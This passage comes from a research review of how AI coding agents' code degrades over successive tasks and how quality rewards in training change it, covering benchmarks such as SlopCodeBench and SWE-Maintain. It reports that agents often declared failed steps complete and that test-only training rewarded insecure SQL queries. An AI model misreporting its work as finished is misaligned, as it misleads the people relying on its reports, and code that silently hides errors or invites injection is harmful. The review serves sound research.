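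No model solved a whole problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints.

To measure structure, Orlanski and colleagues calculate structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. Each function gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity (CC) and its number of lines:

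```
mass    = CC × √lines
erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Suppose the code-search tool has three functions, with these invented figures:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_file` | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| `load_rules` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `print_match` | 2 | 25 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Only `search_file` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 160/200 = 0.80. The agent might add the next feature as more branches inside `search_file`, raising its complexity to 25 and its length to 144 lines. Its mass would then be 25 × √144 = 300, and erosion would rise to 300/340 ≈ 0.88. If the agent writes small new functions instead, erosion falls.

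The erosion measure can change sharply because of its complexity cutoff of 10. Splitting the original `search_file` at an arbitrary point into two 50-line functions, with complexities of 8 and 9, would reduce erosion from 0.80 to zero.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read command-line options with Python's standard library, but the last read seven options by hand, repeating the same pair of branches for each. The agent never moved the repeated logic into a helper.

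Human code can deteriorate too, so Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements on 473 open-source Python repositories, at up to 30 points in each one's history.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

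The difference in level is large even when agents are compared with less popular projects. Repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33 for erosion. The difference in speed is harder to interpret, because a step is one new set of requirements for an agent but the gap between two sampled commits for a repository. That gap might contain a small fix or months of work. The agents' programs were also new, while many of the repositories had long-settled designs.

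Average erosion varied widely between models, at 0.49 for GPT 5.5 and 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. It fell with each release of OpenAI's main models, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.49, but rose across Anthropic's Opus models, from 0.70 to 0.75 and then 0.76. Both companies presumably train their models to pass tests, so that kind of training doesn't seem to move erosion in the same direction regardless of other factors. GPT 5.5 had both the lowest erosion and the highest solve rate, which is also evidence against a simple trade-off between the two. But these are finished models with private training recipes, and developers have since replaced them.

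### Asking for better structure

Orlanski and colleagues also tested two prompts meant to improve the code. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, including heavy nesting, unusual defensive checks and "god functions" that do nearly everything. In the "plan-first" prompt, they told the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then reorganise it.

Their summaries of the benefit disagree. The abstract says that quality prompts cut initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, while the body gives a maximum of 62.3% for initial erosion. The detailed results, which are averages over all checkpoints, show the following changes with the anti-slop prompt:

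| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 (−34%) | 0.46 → 0.31 (−33%) | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 (−45%) | 0.33 → 0.24 (−27%) | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 (−57%) | 0.32 → 0.21 (−34%) | 14.8% → 9.2% |

"Up to a third" is therefore about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. With this prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had lower average erosion than the human repositories. These models could write code with less concentrated complexity, and much of the erosion gap between agents and people came from what the basic prompt left out.

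Even with the prompts, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. One possible reason is that from the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt also included an instruction to focus only on the new features, which may have discouraged the agent from reorganising old code. But quality also declined with the plan-first prompt, which included an instruction to reorganise the code every time.

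Tidier code also came with lower solve rates in some cases. GPT 5.5 passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the basic prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt. If this also happened during training, a pass-or-fail reward would favour the messier style. However, the anti-slop prompt discouraged defensive checks, and some of the hidden tests cover error handling, so the failures may have had little to do with structure. GPT 5.3 Codex did no worse overall with the anti-slop prompt, and GPT 5.4 did slightly better with it when only the new tests counted.

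None of these figures shows that erosion made the next change harder. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next, and a correlation of 0.167 between erosion and the next checkpoint's cost. The number of lines was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. Larger programs were therefore more expensive to extend and somewhat more likely to fail, but how their complexity was distributed made little difference. Even the link with size may be indirect, because programs are largest at the late checkpoints, which also have the most requirements to satisfy.

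### Longer series of tasks

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses existing Python projects, whereas SlopCodeBench programs start from nothing. Each of its 100 tasks covers a stretch of a project's history, on average 71 commits over 233 days, and the agents have to make the old version behave like the new one. One agent, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. Another, the programmer, changes the code. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

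Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so for more than half.

The main score, EvoScore, is an average of the agents' progress that can give later rounds more weight:

```
EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ
```

Here aᵢ is the share of the missing tests that pass after round i, or a negative number if fewer tests pass than at the start. Suppose one agent reaches 0.6 in the first round and stays there, while another goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.9. With γ = 1, every round counts equally and the steady agent scores higher, 0.60 to 0.57. With γ = 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before, and the improving agent scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60.

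As γ rises, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen move up the rankings, and models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax move down. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how much the companies value maintainability, and conjecture that it reflects their training strategies. But the improving agent in the example could have been slow to start. The score doesn't measure how either agent organised its code, and the study didn't vary training.

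Chen and colleagues measured code directly on the tasks that models solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, a composite score that includes cyclomatic complexity. The models also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers' extra lines went into abstraction and modularity, but the models may have changed less because the researchers told the programmer agent to make only necessary changes. They also forbade it to run any tests, which probably contributed to the broken tests.

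*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) contains the most demanding series of tasks. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and the agent has two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine recent models, passing 56.8% of steps but completing every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. In 38 of the 69 tasks, no model ever completed every step.

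Across all the models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Bad code from one step could be making the next harder, but there are at least two other explanations. Some tasks are harder than others at every step, so failures would cluster in those tasks even if each step started from perfect code. Most steps also include tests of earlier behaviour, so a single unrepaired fault can cause several failures in a row. Zeng and colleagues say that a comparison in which each step starts from correct reference code is still to be done.

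The analysis of failures shows little sign that agents struggled with tangled code. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents often stopped once their own tests passed, even when those tests were based on a misreading of the specification.

### The same task on human and agent code

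A later task may be hard in itself, so a fair experiment has to run it on two versions of the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues built such pairs from existing benchmarks with a method they call CodeThread:

1. They take a task such as an issue from SWE-bench and delete the bodies of the functions involved, leaving their names and parameters.
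2. An agent rewrites the functions from a written description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the existing tests and has not already resolved the issue.
3. An agent then works on the original issue twice, starting once from the human functions and once from the agent's.

Most of the resulting differences favour human code. The table gives the change in the share of issues resolved, in percentage points, when the agent started from agent code:

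| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code did worse in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The exceptions are mostly small or based on few tasks. For example, the FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from a single task. GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points in the same row comes from two.

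Patel and colleagues then looked at cases where the agent succeeded from one version and failed from the other. Differences in the complexity or length of the inherited functions did not predict which version led to success. But when the agent's functions differed from the human ones in input validation or error handling, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. These odds were also higher when the follow-on patch added more code on the agent version than on the human one.

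An invented example from the search tool shows how such a change can get past the tests:

```python
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}

# Human version: an unknown extension raises an error
def language_of(path):
    return LANGUAGES[path.suffix]

# Agent version: an unknown extension counts as Python
def language_of(path):
    return LANGUAGES.get(path.suffix, "python")
```

Both versions pass tests that use only `.py` files. Suppose the next task is to warn the user about unsupported files. An agent working on the human version can catch the error that these files raise and print a warning. The same change to the agent version would never print the warning, because that version raises no error. Karpathy complained about this habit of not raising errors. Complexity metrics can't detect the problem, because the two functions are equally simple.

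These changes explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the human version led to success and the agent's functions differed from the human's in more than style. The model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%). Most of the other failures remain unexplained. The complexity estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

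CodeThread is also a limited test of abstraction, because the agent fills in functions whose names, parameters and locations people have already chosen. The description it follows can include step-by-step implementation advice. The agent therefore has little opportunity to hard-code Python across a whole program, or to build a parser interface that would prevent this.

### What remains when the earlier tests pass

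*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, which lets agents make slightly larger choices because they decide which files and functions to change. It uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

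Agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. When all earlier tests also had to pass, the rate fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this difference. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the rates differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

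In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code already failed tests from earlier tasks. Pan and colleagues therefore split the results according to whether it did:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
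| Passes earlier tests, next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

The last row excludes cases in which earlier changes had already completed the next task, along with a few that the researchers could not check. In the remaining cases, the agent's own code has a small advantage on the stricter measure (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1 points) and a small disadvantage on the new task alone (−3.8 to +1.6). Neither clearly differs from zero. The overall drop in solving new tasks comes almost entirely from code that had failed earlier tests. Multiplying each group's difference by its share of the pairs gives about 5.1 points from that code and 0.5 from code that passed.

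In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous task, so the next task started without a feature that the developers' version had. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, possibly in part because the tests were written around the developers' own interfaces. But even when the only inherited failures were wrong results, agents' success rate on new tasks was 4.4 percentage points lower.

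A fault in an agent's code can spread to later tasks. In one project, which reads the patches that programmers exchange, an agent had to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. It split the string into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. In the next task, the agent found its own faulty code, copied the same approach into another function and failed again.

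Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain, and they advise teams to protect the tests instead of reviewing agent code for style or structural drift. Their evidence doesn't fully support this advice. The developers' patches in the benchmark changed a median of 17 lines in one file, and each sequence has only three tasks, so poor structure had little time to cause problems. They also found no evidence that properties such as complexity predicted when an agent's earlier change would hurt the next task, but such harm occurred in only 36 cases, too few to rule out even a large effect of complexity.

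One of their own examples shows structure doing harm. A library for scheduling tasks had to work with Python 3, which had dropped the old name `xrange` in favour of `range`. In simplified form:

```python
# Developer: defines the old name once for the whole module
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range

# Agent: replaces the old name only where the task needed it
for tt in range(2, to_test):
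    ...
```

Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. Two tasks later, code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the module, along with another name. The developer had defined both names in one place as a general solution, but the agent's version lacked them, so eight of ten tests failed when the later code was added to it. The setup somewhat exaggerates the harm, because people wrote the later code for the developer's version and would probably have noticed the missing names if they had been working from the agent's.

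### Changing only the tidiness of the code

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain compare code by different authors, so behaviour and structure can both vary. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tried to vary only structure in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They made six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in tidiness. For three pairs, agents made a clean codebase worse by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging helpers into the functions that called them. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messier codebase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs.

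The agent passed an average of 91.3% of hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, which is practically no difference. But it did less work on the cleaner code. It read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The savings varied widely between tasks. On 16 of the 27 tasks meant to be sensitive to tidiness, the agent read fewer tokens on the cleaner code, and on the other 11 it read more. In one project, the clean-up had replaced two functions several hundred lines long with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the clean-up had added helpers around a complicated function but left its main logic alone, and the agent read 8% more. Extra functions evidently help only when they make it easier to find the right place to edit.

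Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells code-analysis tools, and they defined cleanliness by the number of warnings from the company's product. They also chose the repositories and wrote the tasks. But the company has little to gain from a finding that clean code doesn't help agents succeed, which makes that result more credible. A more serious limitation is that the agent passed over 90% of the tests on both versions, so cleaner code could have raised the pass rate only slightly. Each run also covered only a single task, so the study doesn't show whether small savings add up over years or whether messy code eventually causes failures.

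### Messy structure or broken behaviour

Agent-written or untidy code has caused the next agent few extra failures when it still works correctly, so on current evidence most of the measurable difficulty comes from bugs in the existing code.

Over a longer series of tasks, though, the effects of poor structure and inherited test failures are hard to separate, because poor structure often causes broken behaviour. If an agent duplicates a rule in the first task and misses one of the copies in the second, SWE-Maintain would count the result as an inherited test failure, although the duplication caused it. Looking only at code that still passes its tests leaves out such cases. This does not affect the second task in each sequence, which follows only one earlier change, but it could hide some of the harm done by poor structure by the third.

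The experiments also don't compare different architectures for the same program as its requirements change, which is where abstraction should matter most. CodeThread fixes the interfaces in advance, SWE-Maintain uses small patches, and Trivedi and Schmitt kept each project's architecture the same in both versions. SlopCodeBench gives agents full control over the design and then adds requirements that test it, but it has no second version of each program for comparison. Someone could measure the "cascading rewrites" that Orlanski and colleagues predict by running its code-search problem from the second step onward, starting once from a hard-coded version and once from a version with a parser interface.

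More thorough tests during training would discourage the faults that caused most of the harm in SWE-Maintain, but would do much less to discourage patches like the one in the scheduling library, which passed every test that existed when the agent wrote it.

### Agents and people as maintainers

In all of these experiments, agents made the later changes, but in practice people still do most of this work. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent-written files. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had found that the agent that wrote a patch usually wrote the fix too, but they counted only confirmed repairs made within 30 days, which are a small part of maintenance.

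Results for agents may not apply to people. An agent may need only a few more tokens to deal with a confusing 240-line function, whereas a person might need an hour to understand it and might still get it wrong. On the other hand, a person who knows the project may notice that a function silently treats every unknown file as Python, and fix it before building on it. Agents in SWE-Maintain almost never made such repairs. When they started from code that failed earlier tests, all tests passed at the end in only 1.9% of cases, though the agents could not see those tests and nobody had asked them to fix the failures.

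Patel and colleagues considered having developers build on both human-written and agent-written code. That would have required many developers, and it would have been hard to control for how well each one already knew the project.

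## What changes when training also rewards code quality

Several groups have compared copies of the same model trained on tests alone with copies also trained using a quality grader, a program or model that scores code on properties other than passing tests. In every comparison, the extra reward improved the code by the grader's standard. Most of these results don't show whether training on tests alone made the code worse, because few groups also graded the model's code from before training.

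### Adding a quality score to the reward

At the University of Bristol, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a set of 200 Python problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the problems, each with deliberately poor starter code for the model to improve. The reward for each rollout was:

```
reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality
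```

The format score checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code. Correctness is the share of hidden tests passed, so this is not strictly a pass-or-fail reward. The quality score comes from static-analysis tools that look for problems such as high complexity, unused code, missing type annotations and insecure calls. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault:

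```
quality = 1 / (1 + total weight of findings)
```

By this formula, a single low-severity finding with a weight of 1 halves the quality score and lowers the model's reward by 0.25. Failing eight out of ten tests lowers it by only 0.24. The model could therefore gain more by removing that one finding than by making most of the tests pass.

For comparison, Robeyns and Aitchison trained each model again without the quality term. These are the final scores on problems held back from training:

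| Model | Quality, without and with the quality reward | Correctness, without and with the quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

A model might raise its quality score by satisfying the analysis tools without writing better code. Robeyns and Aitchison therefore showed expert annotators pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order and without saying which model wrote which. The annotators preferred the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

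This is good evidence that the code looked better to programmers, but nobody tried to modify it. The solutions were also short functions, which leave little room for abstraction. In one printed pair, the main differences are an unused import in one version and type annotations in the other. In another, the quality-trained model's code still computes a hash of the input that it never uses.

The gap of 0.112 between the Qwen models could also have arisen in different ways. In this table, the starting scores are invented and the final scores are real:

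| Effect of training on correctness alone | Before training | Without quality reward | With quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It made the code worse | 0.878 | 0.766 | 0.878 |
| It had no effect | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.878 |
| It made the code better | 0.700 | 0.766 | 0.878 |

In the top row, the quality reward only prevents a decline in code quality, and the other rows show no decline without it. Robeyns and Aitchison monitored quality during training, but they tabulate scores only from the final iteration and do not describe any decline in the run without the quality reward.

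The formula for training with a KL penalty predicts that extra reward for well-structured solutions makes them more common relative to other passing solutions, even if a pass-or-fail reward would have left the ratio unchanged.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond the rewarded measure. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding code that passed its tests and had no static-analysis findings. When Kadam compared the best of four attempts from the original and trained models, maintainability warnings per thousand lines had fallen from 19.2 to 12.9 in one model and from 20.7 to 14.0 in the other.

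Other measures hardly changed. Cognitive complexity did not clearly change in either model, and a language-model judge gave a clearly higher rating to only one of them. Human ratings rose by an average of 0.07 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The comparison was demanding because Kadam ranked the four attempts partly by their warnings, and this ranking had already improved the original models' code. Even so, most of the measurable gain was a drop in the kind of warning that the reward had penalised.

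Rewarding more than outcomes does not necessarily lower test scores. *Orchard* (2026), which presents an open framework for training agents, reports a score of 69.7% on SWE-bench Verified when the reward also covered how the agent worked, including how it checked its own changes, compared with 69.1% when training rewarded outcomes alone. But OLMo, the smallest of the Bristol models, solved fewer tasks after training with the quality reward, perhaps because that reward gave little weight to correctness.

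### Moving credit between passing patches

Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi tested a quality grader on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a far larger model with 310 billion parameters. Their method, GAGAR, keeps the pass-or-fail reward but changes how strongly training reinforces each passing rollout. After a group of rollouts finishes, a grading agent compares the passing patches, reading the repository and running checks where necessary. Each passing rollout then gets a factor f, from 0.2 for a patch with major defects to 1 for the best.

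Under the simple form of GRPO, every passing rollout has an advantage of 1 − mean(R). GAGAR multiplies this by the rollout's factor and divides by the average factor among the passes:

```
A = (1 − mean(R)) × f / mean(f)
```

Suppose three of eight attempts fix the search tool's crash on unreadable files. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, so each passing attempt would normally get an advantage of 0.625. The grader puts one passing patch in each of the top, middle and bottom tiers. Under Xiaomi's settings, the patches get factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.2, which average 0.683.

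| Passing patch | Factor | Usual advantage | Advantage with GAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the check in one shared function | 1 | 0.625 | 0.915 |
| Adds the check and a redundant helper | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.777 |
| Adds the check and rewrites unrelated code | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.183 |

The passing patches' advantages still add up to 1.875, and the five failures still get −0.375 each. The best passing patch now gets five times as much credit as the worst, but the worst still has a positive advantage, so training reinforces it too, though less strongly.

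If only one attempt passes, or the grader rates all passing attempts equally, GAGAR leaves the advantages unchanged. It can therefore favour a good design only when the passing attempts include both that design and a worse one.

Dividing by the average factor made rollouts grow much less during training. Without it, the three passes in this example would have a total advantage of about 1.28, while the failures would still have −1.875. When Dong and colleagues trained without the division, the average rollout grew from 47,100 tokens to 114,100 in 30 steps. With the division, it grew from 46,500 to 69,900. They also cap the factor by which the division can raise the advantages at 1.5, and recentre the group when the cap applies.

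In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues trained one model with GAGAR and another with ordinary pass-or-fail training, both starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They tested the models on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long programming tasks that shares its name with the open model mentioned earlier. At training step 28, the GAGAR model passed 62.2% of the time and the pass-or-fail model 50.2%.

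Claude Opus 5 rated the quality of anonymised patches for 30 of the tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. GAGAR's patches averaged 4.03, and the pass-or-fail model's averaged 3.70. Among patches that passed, GAGAR's had an average win rate of 69.8%.

These figures probably overstate how much the quality grading improved the code, because they compare a healthy run with a deteriorating one. The pass-or-fail run's pass rate had fallen from 58.5% at step 20, its rollouts were growing rapidly, and more of them were reaching the length limit before the agent had finished. Dong and colleagues stopped the run at step 28 because of this decline. Opus also scored patches that failed the tests, so the run's lower average may partly reflect its larger number of failures.

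The collapse affects the SWE-bench Pro results less. The pass-or-fail model stayed at about 59% from step 16 to step 28, while the GAGAR model reached 62.5%, but only at step 52. The difference is much smaller, and the GAGAR model had more training.

Opus used the same five criteria as a different model that graded patches during training. A higher score shows that the trained model had learned to meet those criteria, which maintainers might weigh differently. Dong and colleagues do not report repeating either run, so they cannot say how often pass-or-fail training would collapse this way. When Xiaomi later used GAGAR in the full training of two models, it compared the results only with other companies' models.

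Dong and colleagues report no quality score for the SFT checkpoint that both runs started from. If its patches scored 3.5, for example, both rewards improved the code, but if they scored 4.0, the pass-or-fail run made it worse. Even a drop in quality would be hard to attribute to the reward not measuring structure, because a model that keeps running out of space may write worse code for that reason alone.

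### Rewarding faster programs

Speed is a useful parallel because two correct programs can differ greatly in running time, and a computer can measure the difference directly. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B to write fast programs. Each task came with a simple baseline program and a faster one written by an expert. The reward for a correct solution depended mainly on how much of the speed gap between the two programs it closed.

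Suppose the baseline takes ten seconds and the expert's program takes two. A correct solution that takes four seconds closes six seconds of the eight-second gap, which earns 0.75, and a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline brings the reward to 0.91. A correct solution that takes twelve seconds gets the minimum of 0.15. A correctness-only reward would give both solutions the same amount.

Jing and colleagues tested the model on 306 tasks that were unlike those in training:

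| Training | Tasks solved | Correct programs no faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 34 | 9 (26.5%) |
| Correctness reward | 153 | 56 (36.6%) |
| Speed reward | 167 | 25 (15.0%) |

The two models solved similar numbers of tasks, but the one trained with the correctness reward wrote slow programs more than twice as often. The speed reward also gave failed programs partial credit if they compiled or ran, which could have contributed to the difference. When a model was trained without this partial credit, 21.5% of its correct programs were slow, though it solved fewer tasks. Rewarding speed therefore seems to have changed which correct programs the model tended to write.

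In the table, the slow share rises from 26.5% for the original model to 36.6% after training with the correctness reward, but this is weak evidence that the reward made programs slower. The difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the original model solved only 34 tasks. Beating the baseline may be harder on the additional tasks that the trained model learned to solve, so the share could rise even if no individual program became slower. The number of tasks with a program faster than the baseline rose from 25 to 97.

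A fairer test uses only tasks the model could solve both before and after training. Jing and colleagues did this on a second benchmark, EffiBench-X, where programs from the speed-trained model ran 3.9% faster than the original model's. They did not report EffiBench-X results for the model trained only on correctness.

### Quality before and after training on tests alone

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test. They graded the same models before training, after training on tests alone, and after training on tests and quality together. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They trained the models with PPO, and the test reward was the share of unit tests passed, with a penalty of −1 for code that did not run.

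They measured quality in two main ways. For maintainability, they ran the type checker MyPy on solutions to 519 programming problems. It looks for faults such as missing type annotations and values of the wrong type. For security, they checked 85 database programs for SQL injection, a flaw that lets someone insert commands into a database query by typing them where the program expects ordinary text. The figures are the percentages of programs with no faults found:

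| Measure | Model size | Before | Tests only | Tests and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 0.5B | 21.8% | 17.3% | 95.6% |
| Maintainability | 3B | 14.1% | 14.6% | 92.7% |
| Maintainability | 7B | 15.8% | 15.0% | 92.3% |
| Security | 0.5B | 54.1% | 4.7% | 89.4% |
| Security | 3B | 45.9% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Security | 7B | 88.2% | 5.9% | 100% |

Training on tests alone barely changed maintainability in the two larger models. The number of programs free of faults rose by three in the 3B model and fell by four in the 7B model. It fell by 23 in the smallest model, but that drop is about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are independent, so it might be chance.

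After training on tests alone, 15.0% of the 7B model's programs passed the type checker, compared with 92.3% after training on tests and quality. A reader who saw only these two scores could easily blame the test reward for a weakness the model already had before training.

The results for correct programs are even closer to what the KL formula predicts. After training on tests alone, the models passed more tests, but the share of correct programs that were free of type-checker faults barely changed. Before training, 58.96% of the 7B model's programs were correct and 10.79% were both correct and free of these faults, so the share was 18.3%. After training, it was 18.2%. For the 3B model, the share went from 19.7% to 20.3%.

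Security was completely different. These two lines return the same rooms for ordinary input:

```python
# Vulnerable: the user's text becomes part of the command
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room_type}'")

# Safe: the database treats the text only as a value
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE type = ?", (room_type,))
```

Before training, the 7B model wrote 55 correct database programs, of which 50 were secure. After training on tests alone, it wrote 74 correct programs, but only three were secure. Security also collapsed in the other two models, so chance in one training run is unlikely to explain the result. On a broader set of security problems, all three models wrote secure programs less often after training, but the drop was much smaller for the two larger models.

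Neither preserving the original mix of solutions nor increasingly favoring the more common one can explain the 7B result, because most of the model's correct programs were secure before training. Vulnerable programs must have gained some advantage during training. They initially passed less often than secure programs (5 of 10, compared with 50 of 75), but by the end 71 of 80 vulnerable programs passed. Vulnerable queries may have been easier for the model to learn to write reliably.

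If so, comparing pass rates before training may not predict which style will win, because a style that starts with a lower pass rate can overtake the other if the model improves at it faster. However, ten programs are too few to estimate a pass rate well, and pass rates on these test problems may differ from those on training problems.

The security result shows that training on tests can almost eliminate a good practice that the tests don't check. But SQL injection is a fault in a program's behaviour, so a test with hostile input can expose it. When Yao and colleagues replaced the security analysis in the reward with such tests, between 82% and 89% of the database programs were secure. There is no similar test for how easy a program will be to change.

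The maintainability result bears more directly on structure, and it suggests that pass-or-fail training leaves maintainability roughly unchanged rather than eroding it. But the result covers only a small part of maintainability. A program with full type annotations can still repeat the same rule in ten places, and a missing annotation is easy to add later. The reference solutions also averaged only about 150 tokens, so the models had almost no chance to build or neglect an abstraction that other code would depend on.

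### The experiment that would isolate the cause

No published study appears to have graded the structure of a coding agent's patches before and after training in real repositories with tests as the only reward. Kadam reviewed 124 studies that trained models to improve code quality and found that only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. None of the 124 measured whether exploiting tests or GRPO's length bias affects code quality.

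Across 13 models from different developers, Kadam found that models with higher pass rates on the DeepSWE benchmark tended to produce code with less structural erosion (a correlation of −0.97). This counts against the idea that capable coding models must write badly structured code. But three of the models were far weaker than the rest, which may account for much of the correlation. The developers also used different data and rewards, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding code quality.

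A better experiment would start from one SFT checkpoint and go roughly as follows:

1. Have the checkpoint attempt a fixed set of repository tasks several times, and grade the structure of the patches that pass.
2. Train several copies with a pass-or-fail reward, using different random seeds, and several more with a reward that also includes quality.
3. Grade each copy at regular intervals on the same tasks, with the same instructions and with judges who do not know which model wrote which patch.
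4. Have one separate agent make the same later change to each of the resulting codebases, and record how often it succeeds and how much work it needs.

Comparing the starting checkpoint with the copies trained on pass-or-fail rewards would test for erosion. The copies trained for code quality would show how much improvement was possible.

The tasks should include both short fixes and long features, with separate results for each, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average. The main comparison should use tasks that the model solves both before and after training. Otherwise, newly solved hard tasks could lower the average quality even if the model still wrote code the same way. If a run begins to collapse, as Xiaomi's did, the researchers should compare checkpoints from before the collapse.

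Repeating some tasks with an explicit request for good structure would help distinguish a lost skill from an unused one.

Human review on this scale would be expensive. If maintainers would accept half of the starting checkpoint's patches, they would need to review about 1,600 independent patches from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 altogether. Reviewing patches for the same tasks before and after training would reduce the number needed, but most of the grading would probably still have to be automatic, with maintainers checking a sample.

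A small part of the experiment would take fairly little extra work, because Dong and colleagues already have a starting checkpoint, later checkpoints from pass-or-fail training, a fixed set of 30 tasks and a judge. They could run the starting checkpoint on those tasks and grade its patches alongside those from step 20, which would give a first indication of whether quality had fallen before the run began to collapse.

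## Whether habits learned from human code survive the training

Suppose a coding agent pastes the same encoding check into five files. Reinforcement learning may have destroyed its ability to put the check in one shared function. The agent may still have that ability but not use it, or the model may never have been good at this kind of design. Someone could tell these cases apart by asking for well-structured code both before and after the training:

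| The skill | Effect of asking before training | Effect of asking after training |
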